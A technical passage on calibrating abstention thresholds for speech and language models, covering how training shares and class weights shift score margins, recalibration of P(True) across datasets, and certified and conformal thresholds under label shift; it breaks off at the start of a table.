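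An empty target consists of one token, so its entire loss falls on the first position. A clip with speech has about 40 tokens, so after averaging within the clip, its first position carries only 1/40 of the clip's loss. At that position, an empty clip therefore counts 40 times as much as a clip with speech, and the optimum becomes

margin = log likelihood ratio + logit(p) + log 40.

The extra term is 3.69. With equal numbers of empty and speech clips, the model in effect trains on data that is 97.6% empty clips. The term is the same at every p, so the slope stays at 1. Anyone moving this model to a site with 5% empty clips would have to subtract 3.69 from its margin for the averaging and another 2.94 for the change in the share of empty clips.

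Plain token averaging would avoid the offset because it gives every first position the same weight, but the model learned slowly with it. A developer could instead keep the averaging within clips and subtract the offset afterwards. A single constant would be only approximate, because short utterances keep more of their weight than long ones and the end token's weights also affect later positions.

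The hidden weight cannot account for all of Whisper-small's intercept. Subtracting 3.69 from 14.57 leaves 10.88, which still corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 53,000.

### Data that the model can separate perfectly

Very large margins are common when a model can fit every training example. For all six Whisper models, Borodin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the decoder's internal state that separated speech from non-speech with an AUROC of 1.00. On such data, increasing the margins always lowers the cross-entropy, so they keep growing until training stops.

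The following idealised calculation, which is not from any of the papers, gives the slope in this case. Suppose all the non-speech clips share one margin u, all the speech clips share another, and training can change each freely. The training loss from non-speech is p log(1 + e^(−u)). Gradient descent raises u at a rate of p/(1 + e^u), which is close to p e^(−u) once u is large. After a training time t, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the margin is about

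u ≈ log(p × t) = log p + log t.

The margin depends on a class's share of the training data because a more common class gets more of the gradient, so its score grows faster. This happens without the model estimating a probability. The table shows how the margin changes relative to training at a 50% share.

| Share p | Change in a calibrated margin | Change in u on separable data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.61 |
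| 30% | −0.85 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.85 | +0.34 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +0.59 |

A straight line fitted to the last column against logit(p) has a slope of exactly 0.5. This holds for any set of shares symmetric around 50%, because log p equals half of logit(p) plus a term that is the same for p and 1 − p. A positive slope alone is therefore not evidence of calibration.

The measured slopes are mostly steeper than this. Only the interval for Whisper-tiny includes 0.5, so the idealised model cannot fully explain them. The model also simplifies the training considerably. Borodin and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so a class with a larger share may not learn faster in the way the model assumes.

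The shape of the curve is a further check, because a calibrated margin rises in a straight line, whereas on separable data almost three quarters of the rise in u occurs below a share of 50%. In the five-point sweep, the margin rose by 1.79 between shares of 20% and 50% and by 1.64 between 50% and 80%. Under the idealised model, the first rise would be about twice the second. The nearly equal rises favour the straight line, but only weakly, because individual margins scatter around the fitted line by about 0.75.

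The training share can also keep affecting the margins long after it has stopped mattering much for decisions. Suppose the non-speech clips are at +1 on a line, the speech clips are at −1, and the model is trained at p = 90%. The margin is then log(0.9t) on non-speech and −log(0.1t) on speech. Both grow in size as training continues, but the difference between their sizes stays at 2.20. The point where the margin is zero therefore moves toward the midpoint, from −0.32 at t = 100 to −0.09 at t = 1,000,000. An experimenter who recorded only the decisions might conclude that the training share had no lasting effect, although the margins would still have a slope of 0.5 against the training log-odds.

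### Class weights in networks that fit their training data

Experiments on image and text classifiers show this loss of influence over decisions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. This range, −5.5 to +5.5 in log-odds, is much wider than the range of shares in the Whisper sweep. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

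Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weight, which removes some of the chance variation. This somewhat inflates the 82%, but changing the weights still had very little effect.

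The result was similar with 5% of the training labels randomly flipped. The true classes then overlapped, but the networks could still memorise the training set, including the wrong labels. The predicted link between weights and probabilities fails here because the network fits each example individually rather than estimating how often similar examples belong to each class.

The effect of class weights can take a long time to disappear. BERT, a Transformer language model, is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data. On a paraphrase recognition task, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle when the class weights were more extreme. Class weights may therefore still affect a network trained for a normal length of time, by an amount that depends on when its developer stopped training.

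*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies this early phase on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. With the ordinary loss, a small network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With the weighted loss, it made balanced progress on all four classes by step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, both losses lead to the same final scores, so the weights affect only the order and speed of learning.

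Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove a related result for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. On separable data, training approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, as slowly as the drift towards the midpoint in the calculation above. But if part of the data cannot be separated, the weights permanently determine the intercept on that part. An abstention score should therefore respond more reliably to its training share if the training set contains clips that are hard to tell apart.

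Regularisation can preserve some of the class weights' influence. Byrd and Lipton found this for L2 regularisation, which stops the margins from growing indefinitely by penalising large network weights, but not for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They point out that the strength of the L2 penalty then determines how much the class weights matter, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, also preserved some influence in one of their architectures, for reasons they could not establish.

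Removing examples had a different effect from weighting them, although the two are equivalent in theory. When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. The boundary with the widest gap between classes depends only on which examples are present, so duplicating or reweighting an example leaves it unchanged, while deleting one can move it. Anyone who varies the class shares should therefore report whether the shares differ in the number of distinct examples or only in how often training repeats them.

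Later studies mostly agree. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that weights had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10, which then faded. *Deep Minimax Classifiers*, which states the equivalence between weights and priors, reports that weighting moves the boundaries of very large networks only slightly and can damage the features they learn. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models responded less to loss weights than smaller ones. The Whisper slopes seem to conflict with these results, but Borodin and colleagues retrained only the end token's weights and measured margins instead of decisions.

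Changing the scores after training avoids the problem. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, examine logit adjustment, which subtracts τ log N from the score of each class, where N is the number of training examples in the class. With two classes, this subtracts τ × logit(p) from the margin. The textbook correction sets τ to 1, but practitioners usually tune it because networks trained until they fit every example do not produce calibrated margins. In this respect τ resembles the scale a. But Mor and Carmon choose τ to reduce the error of the worst class, so its best value does not necessarily measure a.

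### The share of "I don't know" examples in fine-tuning

The same test could be applied to language models that learn to reply "I don't know". According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), developers commonly check which training questions the model can already answer, then train it to answer those and decline the others. Unless the developer resamples the questions, p is the model's error rate on them. An error rate of 60% gives log-odds of +0.41 in favour of declining, while 20% gives −1.39.

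After such training, a model may decline too often or still invent answers, as *Purging the Gray Zone* also notes. A poorly chosen share could cause either fault, but so could wrong labels or a model's inability to tell which questions it can answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes the effect of individual training examples on abstention during fine-tuning as underexplored. No published study appears to have measured the effect of the share directly by fine-tuning one model at several shares with everything else held constant.

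Comparisons of finished models suggest that fine-tuning mostly moves the operating point. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for question answering with retrieved documents, compared three models fine-tuned to abstain with the models they started from. All three declined more of the questions they should have declined, but they also attempted fewer of the answerable ones. One of them, Abstain-R1, failed to decline 12.3% of the questions it should have declined, and it declined 26.9% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, had the same miss rate but declined only 21.3% of the answerable questions.

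On the same benchmark, Trust-Align, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, declined 395 answerable questions. Other systems answered 65.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder in general. However, the model that Trust-Align started from answered only 43.2% of them correctly, so many of the abstentions may have been sensible for that model. These results fit a change of threshold better than a large improvement in ranking, but they do not show how much of the change came from the share of refusals in the training data.

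A sweep to measure the slope would mix two fixed pools of questions in different proportions, keep the number of training steps the same, and record the margin for declining on a separate set of questions. Abstention rates alone would not give the slope, because the number of decisions changed by a one-point rise in the margin depends on how many questions lie near the threshold.

The experimenter would also have to account for reply length. Suppose a refusal has 6 tokens and a typical answer has 120. If the loss is averaged within each example, the first token of a refusal has 20 times the weight of the first token of an answer, which adds log 20, or 3.0, to the margin at that position. Training data with 10% refusals would then have the same effect at the first token as data with 69% refusals.

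## Confidence thresholds carried from one dataset to another

When a system abstains on its less confident answers, the prior π is its error rate, so a harder dataset is enough to shift the prior. An engineer who reuses a confidence threshold on new data may face a prior shift, a miscalibrated score, or both.

Thresholds work well when they are chosen and applied on questions from the same dataset. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to read a language model's internal state after each token of a worked solution and estimate the probability that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system stops writing and abstains. They tested two models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). To make the system abstain on 10% of problems, for example, they chose the threshold that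 would stop 10% of a held-out set. On other problems from the same dataset, the abstention rate missed its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

This success doesn't require calibration. If a fault in the network squared every estimate, the chosen threshold would be squared too, and the system would abstain on the same problems. But if the threshold has to represent the value of abstaining, as t does in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the estimates must be calibrated.

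Davidov and colleagues also trained the network on one dataset and tested it on the other. At each abstention rate, the remaining answers were about as accurate as those from a network trained on the dataset it was tested on. This shows that the ranking of answers transferred, but not that a threshold chosen on GSM8K would produce the intended abstention rate on OlympiadBench. Phi-3, one of the two models, gets 13% of GSM8K problems wrong and 84% of OlympiadBench problems wrong, a rise of 3.6 in the log-odds of error.

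### P(True) and its recalibration

Moon tested thresholds that do have to be on the probability scale, using the same 12 small-model checkpoints as in the work on stated thresholds. The confidence score is P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. The model first answers a question under an instruction never to abstain. In a fresh chat, it then receives the question with that answer and must choose between two letters, one for "true" and one for "false". P(True) is the probability of the letter for "true" divided by the total probability of both letters, averaged over both orders of the options.

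P(True) ranks answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.83 across the checkpoints, but its values are poorly calibrated. At t = 0.75, a threshold on the raw values scored 0.65, below the 0.75 from always abstaining. Moon therefore recalibrated P(True) by isotonic regression on labelled questions. If only 60 of 100 answers with a P(True) near 0.95 are correct, the fitted map converts 0.95 to about 0.60. The system answers when the converted value exceeds t.

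The first test used 250 quiz questions from TriviaQA and 250 questions from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. Moon split the questions into five parts and recalibrated each part with labels from the other four, so the recalibration map always came from similar data. The last column of the table gives the score of a system that answers exactly the questions it would get right.

| Threshold t | Questions answered | Answers that were correct | Score minus that of always abstaining | Best possible |
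|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | +0.001 | +0.047 |

At t = 0.75, the system gains only a tenth of what perfect selection would, so a small error in the threshold could put it below always abstaining. With a prompt line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain" and no external threshold, the checkpoints scored 0.025, 0.008 and −0.005 relative to always abstaining. The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because with it the system answered 46% of the questions instead of 7%. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing them.

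### From TriviaQA to PopQA and back

Moon then fitted the map on one dataset and applied it to the other. The table gives average scores minus the score for always abstaining, some of them calculated from the published differences.

| Threshold t | TriviaQA map on PopQA | Prompt line on PopQA | PopQA map on TriviaQA | Prompt line on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.011 | +0.013 | +0.142 | +0.038 |
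| 0.75 | −0.066 | +0.005 | +0.015 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.002 | −0.009 |

With the TriviaQA map and t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored well below what it would have scored by always abstaining. Since the score is coverage × (accuracy − t), only about 52% of those answers can have been correct, although the map gave each of them a probability above 75%. With the PopQA map, the system was too cautious on TriviaQA. It answered 11% of the questions and got about 89% of those it answered right, so it must have declined many that it should have answered.

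An engineer who uses the same labels to choose a prompt can also choose badly. For each checkpoint, Moon picked whichever of three policies scored best on TriviaQA: the stated rule alone, the rule with the extra line, or always abstaining. At t = 0.75, this method selected the rule with the extra line for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, which worked well on PopQA. At t = 0.5, it selected the rule alone for 10 of them and scored 0.062 below always abstaining on PopQA.

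### Whether lower accuracy on PopQA explains the failure

If the models are less accurate on PopQA, that is a prior shift in correctness. Moon does not calculate how large the shift would have to be, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of the scores, so a threshold on the map's output is a cut-off on P(True). By Bayes' rule, for the answers above any fixed cut-off,

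log-odds that an answer is correct = log(share of correct answers above the cut-off / share of wrong answers above it) + log-odds of the overall accuracy.

A pure prior shift leaves the first term unchanged, so the log-odds of being correct among the answers given change by exactly as much as the log-odds of the overall accuracy.

On TriviaQA, answers above the cut-off were correct more than 75% of the time in the data used for fitting, a log-odds of at least 1.10. On PopQA they were correct about 52% of the time, a log-odds of 0.09. Overall accuracy must then be at least 1.0 lower in log-odds on PopQA. If answers above the cut-off were 82% correct on TriviaQA, as in the mixed test, the difference is 1.4. When forced to answer, the checkpoints got 47% of the mixed questions right on average. A difference of 1.0 would therefore mean accuracies of about 60% on TriviaQA and 35% on PopQA, and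 1.4 would mean about 65% and 30%.

Moon doesn't give the accuracy on each dataset, but differences of this size are plausible. The released OLMo 3 model, one of the 12 checkpoints, got 53% of a set of TriviaQA training questions right. On 483 of the 500 mixed questions, it got 32% right. If it did equally well on the TriviaQA half of the mix, it got about 11% of the PopQA questions right. The 53% leaves out replies that were abstentions or hit the length limit. Counting those as wrong lowers the TriviaQA accuracy and raises the PopQA estimate to 19%. Either estimate is low enough to produce the required shift for this model.

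A pure prior shift fits the reverse direction less well. Suppose the answers above the cut-off were again 82% correct on the fitting dataset, which is now PopQA. On TriviaQA, the answers above the cut-off were 89% correct, a rise of only 0.5 in log-odds, whereas a pure prior shift would produce the same 1.4 change in both directions. The two changes would match if both fitting accuracies were about 74%, slightly below the 75% that the map requires. Sampling error or averaging over 12 checkpoints could explain that small gap, so these figures neither confirm nor exclude a pure prior shift.

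Moon did not correct the map for a new error rate, and the paper doesn't compare P(True) between the two datasets separately for correct and wrong answers. Moon also did not separate the effects of topic, difficulty and popularity, all of which differ between the datasets. A model might, for example, give a higher P(True) to a wrong answer about an obscure person than to one about a celebrity, because it has less information that would contradict the answer. Correcting for the prior would not remove this class-conditional change.

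If the cause is a pure prior shift of 1.0 to 1.4, a true probability of 75% on PopQA corresponds to between 89% and 92% on the TriviaQA map. The remedy is for the system to answer only above that level. An engineer could test this remedy with the existing scores and a sample of labelled PopQA questions.

### How many labels a threshold needs

Recalibration also requires enough labels. For the released OLMo 3 model, Moon fitted the map on up to 2,540 labelled TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from both datasets. The scores below are for t = 0.75, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining earns 0.

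| Labels used for recalibration | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| None (raw P(True)) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

The first 100 labels removed most of the loss, but the system still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. With 200 labels, it achieved almost two thirds of the gain available with 2,540. Small samples are risky because few answers lie near a high threshold. If the true accuracy is 70%, a group of 30 answers will contain at least 23 correct ones about 28% of the time, and so appear to pass a 75% threshold.

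More labels of the same kind don't guarantee success at every threshold. Even with all 2,540 labels, the system scored slightly lower at t = 0.9 than it would have by always abstaining. Half the test questions came from PopQA, and more TriviaQA labels don't show how the map should change for those questions.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

A threshold t written into the prompt requires no labels, but the model has to apply it. Moon's checkpoints hardly applied it, and the line offering "I abstain" changed their abstention rates far more than changing t did. Without that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more often.

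Models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released OLMo 3. No fixed estimate of the probability of being correct can justify both decisions, though the wording of the threshold might change the estimate. At t = 0.75, average abstention rates ranged from 9% to 55% depending on how the instruction was phrased.

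The models might have ignored t because they lacked a usable probability to compare it with. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at t can score well below 1, but even a moderate response of this kind would score 0.22. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

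Prior shift or a miscalibrated score can explain a failure only if the system compares a score with the threshold t. This model's decisions barely depend on t, so neither explains its failure, and correcting the score cannot help.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to make this comparison. The training data included stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was an answer when the recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows how often the resulting models answered, including a version trained at four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

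| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | External threshold on recalibrated P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered less often at 0.3 than at 0.5, although it should answer more often at a lower threshold. Only 3.3% of its training examples at 0.9 had an answer as the target, so it could learn little from them except to abstain. Training at four thresholds corrected the order of the answer rates, but it also used 50% more examples and only one random seed, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

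Neither version scored higher at 0.75 than always abstaining would, and both were sensitive to prompt wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share answered at 0.75 to about 93% in both cases. Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained at the same two thresholds and scored +0.088 at 0.75 on the points scale, compared with −0.054 before training, although this too was a single run.

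### Certified thresholds

An external threshold can come with a statistical guarantee about the error rate among the answers given. Learn-then-Test is one way to obtain it. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use a version that works as follows:

1. List candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. For each one in turn, count the answers and errors it would produce on a labelled calibration set.
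3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, and accept the threshold if the bound is below the promised limit.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 10% and the confidence level is 90%. The strictest threshold produces 100 answers with 4 errors. The upper bound on its error rate is 7.8%, so the threshold passes. The next threshold produces 150 answers with 11 errors. Its observed error rate is 7.3%, but the upper bound is 10.9%, so the procedure stops and keeps the first threshold.

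Certification doesn't need a calibrated score, because it uses the score only to decide which questions to answer. But its guarantee requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from the same pool. A prior shift breaks this condition. Suppose a system gets 20% of all questions wrong and 10% of the ones it answers. If its overall error rate rises to 40% and the distribution of scores stays the same among correct answers and among wrong ones, the error rate among its answers rises to 23%.

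### How often the 10% limit failed under shift

Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds on changed data. Their models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, choose from a numbered list of options, and the probabilities of the option numbers are the confidence scores. The nine shifted tests included new subjects, changed class shares, requests that fit none of the usual options, and reworded or reordered lists. With three training runs per model, there were 27 tests of each method. The table shows how many had an error rate above 10% among the answers given.

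| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% | Average error rate | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% |
| Learned risk score, certified | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 5.2% | 6 of 27 | 6.2% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 12.1% |

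The tests share questions across training runs, so these counts are descriptive and do not represent 27 independent trials. Even so, a certified limit can fail more often than it holds, as in the first row.

The first two methods used the same calibration data and certification procedure, and their scores ranked errors almost equally well on the shifted tests, so the main difference must be where the threshold fell on each task. Saeed and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a single threshold on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with different numbers of options. A top probability of 60% is weak support when there are two options, because the top one always has at least 50%, but with 77 options it leaves an average of about 0.5% for each of the others. The learned risk score is a logistic regression that also uses the number of options and the gap between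 the top two, so it can treat these cases differently.

For some tasks, no useful threshold existed. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B chose correctly on 78.5% of the familiar questions but on only 19.2% of those in Banking77, where it had to identify a bank customer's request from 77 possibilities. This drop in accuracy raises the log-odds of an error by 2.7. By the earlier rule, a prior shift of this size alone would raise the error rate among the answers from 10% to 63%. On Banking77 and a set of financial news topics, 30% to 60% of even the model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong.

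A change in class shares does not always affect the error rate. Saeed and colleagues made some topics in a set of news articles up to 100 times as common as others, and the small model still classified 89% correctly.

The full system compares each input with data it has seen before and applies a separate threshold, meant to be stricter, to unfamiliar inputs. This had little effect, because that threshold was often no stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter of the two to every input reduced the violations to 3 and 2 of 27, but the larger model then answered 52.7% of inputs instead of 60.1%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

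A count of zero violations can also be misleading when a system answers few questions. With a 5% limit on the error rate, the full system had no violations, but the smaller model answered none of the shifted questions and the larger one answered only 1.4%. In a calibration set with 60 answers, a single error gives an upper bound of 6.3%, which is above the limit, so a threshold can pass only if all 60 answers are correct.

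### Conformal prediction and its correction for label shift

Conformal prediction, the method in the last row of the table, returns a set of options instead of a single answer. For each labelled calibration example, it computes an error score for the correct option, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave that option. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the calibration and test data are exchangeable, the set contains the correct option at least 90% of the time.

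A system can abstain whenever the set does not contain exactly one option, as Saeed and colleagues' system did. The 90% guarantee then applies to all inputs taken together, not to the answered inputs alone. Suppose 50 of 100 inputs get a single option, which is wrong for 8 of them, and the other 50 get larger sets, 2 of which miss the correct option. The sets contain the correct option for 90 of the 100 inputs, as guaranteed, but 16% of the system's answers are wrong.

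The average can also hide a complete failure on one class. If class A makes up 90% of the data and its sets always contain the correct option, while the sets for class B never do, the average is 90%. If class B then grows to half of the data, the average falls to 50%, even though the inputs within each class look the same as before.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct for such a change by weighting the calibration examples. Each example counts in proportion to its class's new share divided by its old share. In the case of classes A and B, 100 calibration examples contain 90 from A, which now count 0.56 each, and 10 from B, which count 5 each. The two classes have equal total weight, so reaching 90% overall requires a cut-off that includes about 8 of the 10 examples from B. (The exact method also gives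 some weight to the new input, which makes the cut-off slightly looser, so the sets can be larger.)

The weighted sets keep their full guarantee when the class shares are known, but it holds only in the limit of large samples when the shares are estimated, for instance by the confusion-matrix method. In an experiment on wine quality, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the class shares from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Sets with the true weights closely matched their target, and sets with estimated weights did slightly worse, but both did better than uncorrected sets.

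The correction depends on the first premise of prior shift, that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so it would not protect a classifier from harder questions or new kinds of noise. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that sets a separate cut-off for each class from that class's calibration examples alone. This version keeps its guarantee for any class mix without estimating the shares, but it needs enough labelled examples of every class and tends to return larger sets when the classes overlap.

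For abstention based on confidence, the two classes would be correct and wrong answers. An engineer could set the cut-off so that at most 10% of wrong answers get through, and under a pure prior shift that limit would still hold. But the share of errors among the answers users see would still depend on the model's overall accuracy. Suppose the cut-off lets through 10% of wrong answers and 60% of correct ones. Then 4% of the answers given are wrong if the model is right on 80% of all questions, and 28% are wrong if it is right on only 30%.

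## Telling the explanations apart on a new distribution

The published figures for TriviaQA and PopQA are not enough to tell whether lower accuracy alone made the thresholds fail or whether the scores changed as well. An engineer can usually tell by using a labelled sample of the new data to measure the two error rates at the old threshold, the ROC curve, and the recalibration slope and intercept. The ROC curve plots the share of abstention cases that the system catches against its false-abstention rate, for every possible threshold.

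### What each cause predicts

In the table, Δ is again the change in the log-odds of the prior, and a and c are the scale and offset of the margin.

| Cause | Error rates at the old threshold | ROC curve | Recalibration slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift, calibrated margin | Same | Same | 1 | Δ |
| Scale error, same prior | Same | Same | 1/a | 0 |
| Scale error and prior shift | Same | Same | 1/a | Δ |
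| Offset, same prior | Same | Same | 1 | −c |
| Class-conditional change that raises every margin by d | Change | Same | 1 | −d |
| Other class-conditional changes | Usually change | Usually changes | Any value | Any value |

A scale error or an offset already exists in the old data, so an engineer with old labels should first fit the regression to that data. If only the prior has changed, the slope is the same on both datasets and the intercepts differ by Δ. Counting the labels gives a second estimate of Δ. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error, the distribution of inputs within at least one class has changed.

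The regression alone can miss such a change. In the example with normal log likelihood ratios, a fall in π from 50% to 5% gives a slope of 1, an intercept of −2.94 and a right threshold of 2.94. The results are the same if π stays at 50% but something about the new site raises every margin by 2.94. The error rates at the old threshold of zero differ, however. The prior shift leaves both at 15.9%, while the raised margins give a missed-abstention rate of 0.7% and a false-abstention rate of 68%. To keep the threshold right later, the engineer needs to track the class mix if the prior shifted, or find out what changed in the inputs and whether it will change again.

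These predictions assume that the margin determines the output. For a text generator, this assumption needs a separate check, such as comparing predicted and measured error rates. The training log-odds slope cannot replace the recalibration slope here because it does not depend on the new data.

### A scale error at a 5% prior, in numbers

Suppose the margin has a = 2 and c = 0, and π falls from 50% to 5%. With enough labels, the regression gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −2.94. The fitted log-odds are zero where 0.5 × margin = 2.94, so the correct threshold is 5.89. Using the intercept without the slope would give only the textbook correction.

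The table gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression.

| | True value | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Intercept | −2.94 | −4.3 to −1.6 | −3.4 to −2.5 |
| Right threshold | 5.89 | 2.6 to 9.2 | 4.9 to 6.9 |

With 1,000 labels, any threshold in the interval gives an error rate of at most 4.2%, compared with the best possible 4.0%. With 100 labels, the low end of the interval gives 6.5%, which is worse than the 5% from never abstaining. Even these intervals are optimistic for 100 labels, because such a sample contains only about five abstention cases. (A hundred labels were also too few to recalibrate P(True) at a threshold of 75%.)

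An engineer can get more information from the same number of labels by labelling a larger share of the inputs with high margins. The regression estimates the log-odds at a given margin, so choosing inputs by their margin does not bias the estimate as long as the straight-line model holds. To estimate the prior or the error rates from such a sample, the engineer has to reweight the inputs to their original proportions.

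Estimating the error rates takes more labels than estimating the slope. A random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 abstention cases. If the system misses 8 of them, the 95% interval for the missed-abstention rate runs from 8% to 29%, so a moderate change in what the abstention cases look like could go unnoticed.

### Why unlabelled data cannot decide

Suppose a score is either high or low, and is high for 80% of abstention cases and 20% of other inputs. With π at 50%, half of all scores are high. On new data, only 32% are. The table shows two explanations that fit the 32% exactly.

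| | The prior fell | The abstention cases changed |
|---|---|---|
| π | 20% | 50% |
| Abstention cases with a high score | 80% | 44% |
| Other inputs with a high score | 20% | 20% |
| All inputs with a high score | 32% | 32% |
| Chance that a high score calls for abstention | 50% | 69% |
| Chance that a low score calls for abstention | 6% | 41% |

If a missed abstention does twice as much harm as a false one, the system should abstain whenever the chance that an input calls for abstention exceeds one third. It should therefore answer the inputs with low scores in the first case and abstain on every input in the second.

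A more detailed score would not necessarily help. If, for example, 60% of the abstention cases came to look exactly like ordinary inputs, the 80% would fall to 44%. Then 20% of all inputs would look like the old abstention cases and the rest would look like ordinary inputs, just as if π had fallen to 20%. Nobody could tell the two situations apart without labels, even from the complete inputs.

Unlabelled data can still rule out a pure prior shift. Under prior shift, the new scores must be a mixture of the two old class distributions. If 20% of the old scores in one class and 80% in the other were high, then between 20% and 80% of the new scores must be high. If only 10% were high, no class prior π would fit.

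### Tests that do without labels

Lipton and colleagues test for a change in the class shares by comparing a classifier's predictions on the old and new data. They compare predictions instead of inputs because distributions are much harder to compare in many dimensions, and a classifier reduces each input to one. If the distribution of inputs within each class is known to be unchanged, a significant difference shows that the class shares have changed. Otherwise, it shows only that something has changed. In the example above, the test would give the same result under both explanations.

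Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to go further and identify the kind of shift from unlabelled images. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on reference images and new images. Also compare general image features from a second network, trained without disease labels. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
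2. Estimate the new disease prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images to match that prevalence, and repeat the comparisons.
4. If the features no longer differ, report a prevalence shift. If they still differ, report a change in the images, and add a prevalence shift if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after it.

The second network is necessary because many changes in the images don't show up in the classifier's outputs. On chest X-rays, fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of female to male patients showed up there. With 500 new images, the full method correctly identified prevalence shifts in 85% of trials and changes of scanner or image source in 89%. Combinations of the two kinds of shift were harder to identify, and accuracy averaged 85% with 1,000 images.

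These results are consistent with the two-valued example. The shifts came from resampling real images, and a different scanner leaves traces that a disease does not. If 60% of the diseased images came to look exactly like healthy ones, the method would report a prevalence shift. An engineer can therefore treat its output as a warning against correcting for the prior, but not as confirmation that the correction is right.

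### Eight recalibrations with different assumptions

Even a known prior does not determine the correction. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies a common problem in banking, where a lender has unlabelled data on current borrowers and an estimate of the fraction who will default. Many different transformations of the old probabilities will give an average that matches this estimate.

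In Tasche's constructed example, 1% of the original borrowers default and the target is 5%. The scores range from 0 to 16 and are distributed quite differently in the new data. Tasche recalibrates the same scores in eight ways. The table shows four of these recalibrations, each with its implied AUROC, which is the AUROC the scores would have on the new data if the recalibrated probabilities were correct. The AUROC on the original data was 0.802.

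| Method | What it does | Average probability | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
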